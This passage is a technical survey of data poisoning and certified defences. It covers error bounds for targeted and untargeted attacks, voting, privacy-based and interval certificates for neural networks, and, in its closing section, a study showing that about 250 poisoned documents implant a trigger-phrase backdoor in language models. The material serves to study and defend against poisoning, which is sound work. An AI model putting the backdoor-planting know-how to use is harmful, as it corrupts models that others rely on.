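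Setting t = √(ln|H|/η) makes the bounds on the loss of accuracy and the effect of the attack both proportional to √(η ln|H|). For a list of 51 thresholds and η = 0.0001, t is about 198. The loss of accuracy is then at most 2.0% and the effect of the attack at most 7.9%, plus a sampling error that vanishes as n grows. The conversion from privacy to stability tightens the bound on the attack's effect, because a factor of e^(2tη) allows the prediction to move by at most tanh(tη), which is 2.0% here.

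For infinite classes, the learner first builds a list of classifiers from a small random subset of the records, as Dagan and Feldman do. It draws about √(d/η)/2 records, or 158 for d = 10 and η = 0.0001. A subset this small contains a forged record with probability of order √(dη), but it is large enough for the list to include a classifier whose error is within about √(dη) of the best in the class. The learner takes the subset from one half of the data and counts mistakes on the other half.

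The upper bound on the excess error, with its published constants, is 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)). For d = 10, this falls below 1 only when the attacker forges fewer than about 4 records in 10 million. The matching lower bound is √(dη)/36. The theorem therefore establishes how the error scales, but a lender can learn little from it about the error's actual size.

### The poisoned-coin lower bound

The lower bound also starts with a single type of applicant. Let F(q) again be the probability of approval after training on clean data, this time for a learner that may be randomised. At q = 1/2 + √η, refusing everyone has an error rate 2√η higher than approving everyone, so a learner whose clean excess error is well below √η must usually approve. By symmetry, it must usually refuse at q = 1/2 − √η.

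Suppose that η = 0.0001 and that F rises from 0.1 at q = 0.49 to 0.9 at q = 0.51. If we divide this interval into 100 steps of length 2η = 0.0002, F must rise by at least 0.008 on at least one of them. The attacker chooses the repayment rate in the middle of that step. If the applicant would repay, the attacker turns enough repaid loans into defaults to lower the apparent rate by η. If the applicant would default, the attacker raises it by η. The learner is then less likely to approve an applicant who would repay and more likely to approve one who would default. The excess error is at least half the rise in F over that step, or 0.4%.

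For general η, the interval has about 1/√η steps, so the excess error is of order √η. Collecting more data does not reduce this error, because the poisoned records are indistinguishable from a clean sample with a slightly different repayment rate.

For VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d equally common types, each with its own repayment rate. The target's type has about n/d records, so a budget of ηn amounts to a fraction dη of them, and the excess error rises to √(dη). But the attacker must fix all the repayment rates before knowing the target, so a learner might infer one type's rate from the others. To prevent this, the attacker draws each rate independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner.

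This distribution has only finitely many possible rates, and they do not depend on n. For any learner, there is therefore at least one fixed population on which its excess error is of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. A lender with such a population cannot count on more records to remove this error.

The table compares the two optimal rates for d = 10, without constants and logarithms.

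| Forged records per million | Realizable error, dη | Agnostic excess error, √(dη) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |

In the realizable setting, an attacker has to outweigh nearly all the evidence about the target's type. A few forged records can be enough in the agnostic setting, because the honest records may already be almost evenly divided. To reduce the error tenfold, the number of forged records must fall to a tenth in the realizable setting and to a hundredth in the agnostic setting.

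### Attackers who know the random numbers

An attacker who knows the learner's random numbers faces what is in effect a deterministic learner, but the attack on deterministic learners need not work here. Chornomaz and colleagues prove this by constructing, from any randomised learner, another whose error against attackers who know its random numbers is no higher than the original's error against attackers who do not.

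The new learner uses the shared random number u from earlier sections and approves if u is at most the original learner's approval probability p. The attacker's best strategy is to choose records that make p as low as possible if the applicant would repay, and as high as possible if the applicant would default. Neither choice depends on u, so an attacker who knows u can predict whether the attack will succeed but cannot use u to design a better one.

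The attack on deterministic learners required a population D to which the particular learner was vulnerable. When u = 0.3, the learner is vulnerable to a population for which p tends to be near 0.3, and when u = 0.7, it is vulnerable to a different population. The attacker must choose D before the learner draws u, so D usually doesn't match the value drawn. If the attacker could choose D afterwards, the randomised learner would have no advantage over a deterministic one.

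The original learner may be much more vulnerable if its random numbers leak. Suppose it trains one model on 500 of 50,000 records, and the attacker knows which 500. The attacker can then put five forged records in that subset, where they make up 1% of the data instead of 0.01% of the full set. The new learner avoids this because p is an average over all possible subsets, but the lender must train many models to estimate p.

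### What stability and privacy give

The general tools from earlier sections lead to most of these rates in a few lines. We again leave out constants and logarithms. Dagan and Feldman's stable learner needs about d/(γα) + d/α² records for an excess error of α. With n records, it can therefore have a rate of about γ = d/(αn), as long as n is at least d/α². Replacing k = ηn records moves a prediction by at most

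kγ = ηn · d/(αn) = dη/α.

The excess error under attack is then at most α + dη/α. This bound is smallest at α = √(dη), where it equals 2√(dη) and the condition on n becomes n ≥ 1/η. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, each term of the bound is then 3.2%. The stability theorem of 2020 therefore already implies the optimal agnostic rate, and the construction with u extends this result to attackers who know the random numbers.

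In the realizable setting, the same method cannot reach the optimal rate. Dagan and Feldman's lower bound for stable learners, n ≥ (d − 1)/(8γα), holds there too. It implies that kγ is at least η(d − 1)/(8α), so the sum α + kγ is at least

√(η(d − 1)/2),

whatever the learner. (The lower bound requires α ≤ 1/4, but a larger α already makes the sum exceed 1/4.) In the example this is 2.1%, while dη is 0.1%. The limit applies to the method of proof, since better learners exist. Adding γ for every forged record assumes that each one has the largest possible effect, even on a prediction that is almost certain.

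Privacy avoids this problem because it bounds the ratio by which a small probability can grow. Dwork and Feldman's soft majority vote makes ε-private predictions with error α from about d/(εα) records in the realizable setting, so n records allow ε = d/(αn). Replacing ηn records multiplies the probability of a mistake by at most e^(kε) = e^(dη/α), and the error under attack is at most

α · e^(dη/α).

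This bound is smallest at α = dη, where it equals e · dη, or 0.27% in the example. The soft vote therefore matches the optimal realizable rate up to logarithms. The learner of Hanneke and colleagues also takes a vote among models trained on disjoint parts of the data, which helps explain the match.

We can use the same calculation for populations between the two extremes. The private learner that Li and colleagues developed in 2025 needs about d/(εα) + d/α² records in the agnostic setting, so its error under attack is at most (OPT + α) · e^(dη/α). If OPT is larger than dη, setting α = √(OPT · dη) gives an excess error of order √(OPT · dη). In the example, with OPT = 8%, the excess error is 0.9% instead of 3.2%. The lender needs a rough idea of OPT to choose α, and at least 1/(OPT · η) = 125,000 records. The rate √(dη) is thus a worst case, which arises when even the best classifier is wrong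 nearly half the time.

### Attackers who do not know the test point

Randomness also helps against untargeted attacks, in which the attacker prepares one poisoned dataset to raise the overall error. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) determines the lowest achievable error for several such attacks. In all of them, some classifier in the class is always right on clean data, and the error measures disagreement with that classifier.

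| Attack on a fraction η of the records | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces records at random positions ("malicious noise") | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) |
| Replaces records of the attacker's choice ("nasty noise") | 2η | 3η/2 |
| The same, but the learner knows how descriptions are distributed | 2η | η |
| Changes labels only | 2η | η |

The 2η limit for deterministic learners comes from a single common type of applicant. Suppose 2% of applicants share a description, and two classifiers disagree only about this type. An attacker with η = 1% can flip half of the type's labels, so the data look the same whichever classifier is right. A deterministic learner must give all these applicants the same answer, and if that answer is wrong, it errs on 2% of all applicants. A learner that tosses a fair coin for each of them errs on 1% of all applicants on average,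 whichever classifier is right.

Without such common types, a deterministic classifier can do almost as well. The lender can toss the coin once for each description and keep the result. About half of the uncertain descriptions then get the right label, and no single description has much effect on the overall error.

Knowing the distribution of descriptions lets the learner detect records that the attacker has moved. If one kind of applicant appears in the data too often, the excess is evidence of forgery. Blanc shows that a clean, unlabelled sample of applicants is enough for this.

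Blanc's result for malicious noise answers a question from 1999, when Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used randomness to reduce the deterministic error by a factor of 6/7 with a reasonable amount of data. Blanc's learner keeps a weighted mixture of classifiers. In each round it adds the classifier from the class that would make its current predictions look worst if it were the true one. Getting within ε of the optimal error takes about 1/ε rounds and d/ε² records. Each round requires only a standard search for the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes.

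None of these optimal errors depends on d, whereas the optimal error under targeted poisoning grows with it. The difference arises because each rare type in the realizable lower bound has about ηn/2 records, so an untargeted attacker can overwrite the records of only about two types. A targeted attacker first sees the applicant's type and uses the whole budget on it, so all d − 1 types are at risk. Randomness also matters more for targeted attacks. It at most halves the errors in the table, but in the agnostic targeted game randomized learners can work where deterministic learners are almost always wrong.

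### Certifying that a prediction is correct

A learner with a low average error can still decide an individual application wrongly. The certificates in the previous section do not rule this out, because they guarantee only that an attack cannot change the decision. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that certifies correctness. It returns a label and a fraction η, and the label is guaranteed to be right if the attacker replaced at most a fraction η of the records and the true rule belongs to the class. A lender that refuses everyone cannot give this guarantee unless refusing everyone is the only rule in the class.

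To decide on an applicant, the learner finds the fewest training mistakes that any classifier in the class can make while approving the applicant, and the fewest while refusing. Suppose that, on 10,000 records, the best threshold that refuses makes 3 mistakes and the best one that approves makes 120. The learner refuses, and certifies that this is correct if at most 119 records are forged. The true rule makes no mistakes on honest records, so it would then make at most 119 mistakes. Every threshold that approves makes at least 120, so the true rule must refuse. The lender can run both searches with ordinary training software by adding 10,001 copies of the applicant to the data, first with one label and then with the other.

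Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner can certify more. Suppose another classifier disagrees with the true rule about the applicant and differs from it on at most a fraction 2η of the clean records. The attacker can relabel half of the records on which the two differ. Either rule could then have produced the data with at most a fraction η of the records changed, so the learner cannot safely certify either answer. The learner can certify an applicant against every attack of size η exactly when all classifiers that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction 2η of the clean records agree with it on the applicant.

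The share of applicants who qualify depends on the class and the population. For thresholds, the only uncertain applicants are those with incomes near the true cutoff, at most a share 2η of all applicants on each side. With 1% of the records forged and plenty of data, at least 96% of applicants qualify. For linear classifiers with d = 9 and descriptions spread evenly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that more than 80% qualify.

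For other classes, the share of decisions that can be certified as correct can be zero. Suppose the class contains every rule that approves one range of incomes and refuses everyone else, and that nobody actually repays. For any applicant, some rule in the class wrongly approves a very narrow range of incomes around theirs and is correct about everyone else. No refusal can then be certified as correct, even though the class has d = 2 and the majority vote of Hanneke and colleagues is wrong about at most 84η of applicants under attack.

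An attacker can also target the certificates. If the true rule belongs to the class and the attacker stays within the certified budget, forged records cannot produce a wrong label with a valid certificate, but they can reduce the fraction of predictions that are certified until the certificates are useless. If no classifier is perfect even on clean data, an attacker can cause a certified mistake, but only on applicants whom every low-error classifier in the class also gets wrong.

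## Certificates for trained networks

Ordinary neural network training has no useful proven stability rate. For most network certificates, the defender therefore trains many networks, on different parts of the data or with added noise, and takes a vote among their predictions. Researchers test these methods mainly on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images whose predicted label is correct and certified against k changes to the training set.

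### Voting over disjoint parts

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the simplest method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA):

1. Assign each training image to one of r parts by a hash of its contents.
2. Train one network on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of images, so that the part fully determines the network.
3. Let the r networks vote on the test image.
4. If the winning label has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, certify the winner against every k with v₁ − v₂ > 2k.

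This is the margin condition with γ = 1/r. The defender can count all the votes, so the certificate has no failure probability. It covers k insertions or deletions of images, and a replacement can count as two of these changes.

On MNIST, with 3,000 parts of 20 images each, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 509 changes. On CIFAR-10, their best result for half of the test images was nine changes, with 50 parts of 1,000 images each.

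Splitting the training data into more parts lowers γ but can weaken the certificates. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 raises the highest possible certificate from 24 changes to 124, but lowers the number certified for half of the images from nine to five. With 250 parts, each network trains on only 200 photographs, so the networks make many mistakes and often disagree, which shrinks the vote gaps.

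*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting by the same networks, in which each votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. This raised certified accuracy by up to 3–4%, and by about 12–27% over the previous best when applied to a boosted version of DPA.

### Voting over random subsets

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, train each network on m images drawn at random with replacement. There are far too many possible subsets to train on all of them, so the defender trains a sample of networks and estimates the vote probabilities. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, turns the vote counts into a lower limit p₁ for the winning label and an upper limit p₂ for the runner-up. The certificate is the largest k for which

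p₁ − p₂ > 2[1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ].

The bracketed term is the chance that a subset contains at least one of the k altered images. Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 changes to the training data. Rose and Oprea later proved that the condition is exact if no two records are identical, meaning that no method that uses only p₁ and p₂ can certify more.

Estimation lowers the certificate only slightly when the networks agree. With subsets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the condition allows at most 34 altered images, even if every possible network gives the same label. If the defender trains 1,000 networks and they all agree, the certificate is still 32. This follows from dividing a total failure probability of 0.001 across 10,000 test images and ten labels, which leaves 10⁻⁸ for each limit and gives a p₁ of 0.98.

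### Noise in the training steps

A defender can also add noise during training. At each step, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) draws a random batch of examples, shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. This makes the trained weights, and every prediction made from them, differentially private. Ma and colleagues used group privacy to bound the average damage that poisoning can do to such a learner. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, certified individual predictions.

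The number of changes a certificate covers depends heavily on how the defender describes the privacy of the training. A single pair (ε, δ) is one point on a curve, the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Saxena and colleagues use the whole curve in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. Their CIFAR-10 settings illustrate the benefit over using a single pair. The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 3 times the maximum gradient length, each image enters a batch with probability q = 128/50,000, and training runs for T = 3,125 steps, or eight passes through the data.

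Saxena and colleagues observe that at these settings each step behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q. Adding or removing k images then has about the same effect as moving a normal distribution by kμ standard deviations, where

μ = q√T/σ ≈ 0.048.

With two labels, the majority label stays the same if k is below Φ⁻¹(p₁)/μ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The same approximation gives a stability rate of γ = 0.019 per added or removed image, and one valid privacy pair is ε = 0.152 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The table compares the certificates derived from each description.

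| Probability of the majority label | Linear bound kγ | Group privacy from one pair (ε, δ) | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 25 | 48 |
| 0.999 | 26 | 40 | 64 |

The linear bound hardly improves as the networks become more certain, and the single pair is weak for uncertain predictions. The whole curve is better than either in every row.

Liu and colleagues used Rényi divergences, another family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, rather than a single pair. They treated k changed examples as one group. Saxena and colleagues found an error in this analysis. The analysis limited the whole group's shift of the gradient sum to the most that one example can cause, but k examples can shift the sum k times as far. The corrected bound divides the noise level by k.

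The corrected bound is valid but pessimistic, because it treats every batch as containing either none of the changed examples or the equivalent of all k. With k = 50 and the settings above, about 12% of batches contain at least one changed example, and nearly all of those contain only one or two. The newer analysis uses the actual binomial distribution of the number of changed examples in a batch.

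### Combining privacy profiles

Each training step contributes to the final privacy profile, as does any noise added to the test image. Saxena and colleagues combine these contributions using the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities on the two datasets. The losses of independent steps add, so repeated convolution gives the distribution of the total loss. This distribution determines the profile, which goes into the certification condition described earlier.

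The defender also treats additions and removals separately. A budget of k changes can mean k additions, k removals or any mixture, which makes k + 1 cases. The defender certifies each case with its own curve and keeps the weakest result. Merging the curves first would assume an attacker at least as strong as any real one, and usually stronger.

The parts are separate, so one framework covers several defences. The experiments combine DP-SGD or DPA with Gaussian noise on the test image to certify against backdoor attacks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new analysis certified more of the DP-SGD networks' predictions than the Rényi method did. Longer training weakens the certificates, as expected from the formula for μ. Going from 8 to 15 passes raises μ by 37%, which would reduce each certificate in the last column of the table by about a quarter.

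All the networks in these experiments started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger public image collection. This pretraining makes DP-SGD far more accurate than it would be from scratch, but the certificates cover only changes to MNIST or CIFAR-10, not poisoning of ImageNet.

### Noise in the data

Rose and Oprea randomise the training data without changing the training algorithm. For each network, they draw a random subset with replacement, add noise to the images, and sometimes replace labels at random. They can also add noise to the test image. They specify how many training images the attacker can change and by how much, whether the attacker can change labels, and how much the attacker can change the test image.

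The calculation compares the clean and poisoned inputs by f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average under Q of f(P/Q). Total variation distance is the case f(u) = |u − 1|/2. The certificate takes three steps:

1. Pair each random subset of the clean data with the same positions in the poisoned data. The divergence between the pair depends only on how many altered images the subset contains.
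2. Average these divergences over the binomial distribution of that number. For subsets of size m this takes m + 1 terms, although there are nᵐ possible subsets.
3. Consider all ways to divide probability among the winner, the runner-up and the other labels that stay within the resulting divergence limits. Certify the prediction if the runner-up can't overtake the winner in any of them.

The strongest certificates use hockey-stick divergences, which measure the same thing as the privacy profile. The two frameworks of 2026 therefore use the same curve. One needs a private training algorithm, while the other works with any algorithm but needs noise in the data.

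The experiments used 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with overall confidence of 99.9%. The largest gains came on a two-class version of MNIST with 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Certified accuracy stayed above 45% against a backdoor attacker who could alter 2% of the training images and move each of them and the test image by a distance of 1 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1). RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the full training set without subsampling, had essentially zero certified accuracy when the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images.

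Subsampling explains the difference. Two per cent of the data is 260 images, and altering each by 1 moves the full training set by √260, or about 16. A random subset of 100 images contains about two altered images, so it moves by only about 1.4, which noise with a standard deviation of 1 can largely hide.

This result also shows the limits of a single stability number. At these settings, the average total variation distance between the clean and poisoned inputs is about 0.59, even at the higher of the two noise levels tested. Total variation alone would certify no test image, because the condition p₁ − p₂ > 2 · 0.59 can never hold when p₁ − p₂ is at most 1. The certificates come from the rest of the curve, which limits how fast a very small probability can grow.

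Noise is less useful against stronger attackers. On the full MNIST set, the certificates with noise were much better than those of plain bagging when the attacker could move each altered image by 1, but nearly the same when the attacker could move it by 2. Random labels helped only in two-class problems, because the label is a network's only information about the right answer. On the digits 1 and 7, combining label and image noise extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training set. Plain bagging with the same subsets of 30 images cannot certify against attacks on more than 2.3%, even if all the networks agree.

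### Bounding the training run itself

A deterministic classifier that depends on its training data has a stability rate of 1, but a particular training set may be far from any dataset that would change a given prediction. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* to certify a single ordinary network, without random subsets, added noise or votes.

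The algorithm trains the network as usual and keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value the attacker could have given it. At each step, it bounds the gradient of every example over all weights in the current intervals. For each weight, it then assumes the attacker alters the n examples in the batch that could move that weight furthest, and widens the weight's interval to match. After training, it bounds the network's output over all weights in the final intervals. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

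Computing the intervals typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the intervals grow quickly. Suppose gradients lie between −1 and 1, batches have 100 examples, the learning rate is 0.1 and the attacker can replace one example per batch. Each step can widen a weight's interval by 0.002, so 1,000 steps can widen it by 2. This excludes the effect of uncertain weights on the gradients of unaltered examples. The method also lets the attacker alter different examples for each weight, which no real attacker could do.

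Useful guarantees therefore require large batches, short training and small networks, or fine-tuning of only the last layers. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of which showed a disease the network had not seen. The guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning only when an attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch. Guarantees against backdoor attacks were much weaker. Even with no poisoned training data, allowing a change of 0.009 per pixel in the test scan pushed guaranteed accuracy below 50%.

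On MNIST with flipped labels, the method did not beat DPA at any attack size. DPA used 3,000 networks for this comparison, so the newer method's advantages are that it needs less compute and applies to the model a defender already has.

### Accuracy and computing cost

Small subsets make the networks less accurate. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean data was about 70% with the training data split into 50 parts, 56% with 250 and 45% with 1,000. The network that Zhu and colleagues trained on their whole CIFAR-10 pool reached 97%. Accuracy falls much less on MNIST, where networks trained on 20 digits each reached 93% by voting. Certificates by voting are therefore practical for problems that a network can learn from few examples, but they greatly reduce accuracy on other problems.

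The methods differ more in the computation they require than in their certificates. DPA uses each training image once per pass, so training its r networks takes about as much computation as training one ordinary network, but the defender must store all r networks and run them on every test image. Bagging with 1,000 networks and subsets of 1,000 images processes a million images per pass, 20 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set.

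DP-SGD requires the most computation, because the defender must train many networks on the full dataset to estimate p₁. The certificate of 64 in the table applies only if the majority label has probability at least 0.999. To show this with 99.9% confidence, the defender must train about 6,900 networks and find that they all agree. For a probability of 0.99 and a certificate of 48, about 690 networks that all agree are enough.

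### Certified budgets and actual attacks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how often attacks succeed against ordinary networks. The attacker knew the training data and the network's design, and could alter 500 of the CIFAR-10 training images (1%) by amounts too small for people to notice, but could not change labels. The researchers targeted 100 test photographs of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other labels in turn, and repeated every attack on eight networks.

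The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but success varied greatly between targets. About 59% of the 900 attacks worked on all eight networks, and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The easiest targets were images that networks classify inconsistently. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each test image by how often the networks labelled it correctly over the 40 passes of training. Attacks on low-scoring images succeeded 94% of the time, compared with as little as 47% for some target labels on high-scoring images.

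This score resembles the vote share in a certificate, since both measure how consistently different networks label an image. A defender can use it to decide which predictions to protect first, but it provides no guarantee. The estimate of the smallest budget an attacker needs provides no guarantee either. It bounds the number of poisoned examples needed to reach one particular set of weights that gives the wrong label, and an attacker might need fewer examples to reach other weights that do the same damage.

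DPA's nine certified changes on CIFAR-10 are less than a fiftieth of the 500 images in these attacks. The two numbers describe different situations, because the certificate covers any change to the images and labels, while the attacks targeted single networks rather than ensembles. An ensemble may well withstand far more changes than its certificate guarantees, but the certificate doesn't show whether it does.

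Certificates for small changes do not close the gap either, although they seem better suited to such an attacker. A common limit in this kind of attack is 8 of 255 brightness levels for each pixel value, which allows a total distance of 1.74 over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. With the noise level of 0.35 that Rose and Oprea used on CIFAR-10, one such image in a subset already gives a total variation distance of 0.99, so the certificate is hardly better than that of plain bagging.

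### Language models

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to teach the behaviour at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the training data.

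If 250 documents take the probability of gibberish from nearly 0 to nearly 1, at least one of them must change it by about 1/250, or 0.004. The stability rate of ordinary training is therefore at least about 0.004 for both small and large models. A learner whose rate fell in proportion to 1/n would have become more than 20 times as stable over the same range.

Voting could in principle stop this attack, but each model would have far less training data. To withstand 250 inserted documents, DPA needs to split the data into at least 501 parts, even if the models trained on them agree perfectly on clean data. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens (word fragments), or 20 per parameter. Split into 501 parts, that data would give each model about 520 million tokens, enough for about 26 million parameters at the same ratio. That is less than a twentieth of the size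 of the smallest model in the study.

Certificates for generated text are also much less developed than those for labels. Saxena and colleagues and Rose and Oprea tested only image classifiers, and Sosnin and colleagues tested classifiers and models that predict a number. The definitions extend to text, because a whole response can take the place of the label. If a service has 1,000 models trained on disjoint parts of the training data and picks one at random to write each response, five inserted documents change the probability of any kind of response, such as gibberish or dangerous advice, by at most 0.005.

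The service must use the same model for the whole response. If it picks a new model for every token, a 200-token response has a 63% chance of using at least one of the five poisoned models, and a single bad token can change every token after it.

A majority vote on each token gives a certificate for the exact text. If the leading token is more than 2k votes ahead at every position, k inserted documents cannot change the response. The first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second with the same preceding text, and the same holds for each later token. But the closest vote determines the certificate for the whole response. There are usually several good ways to continue a sentence, and a near tie between two synonyms reduces the certificate to zero even if both lead to the same answer. A useful certificate would have to cover the meaning of a response, and the defender would need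 a reliable way to decide when two responses mean the same thing.
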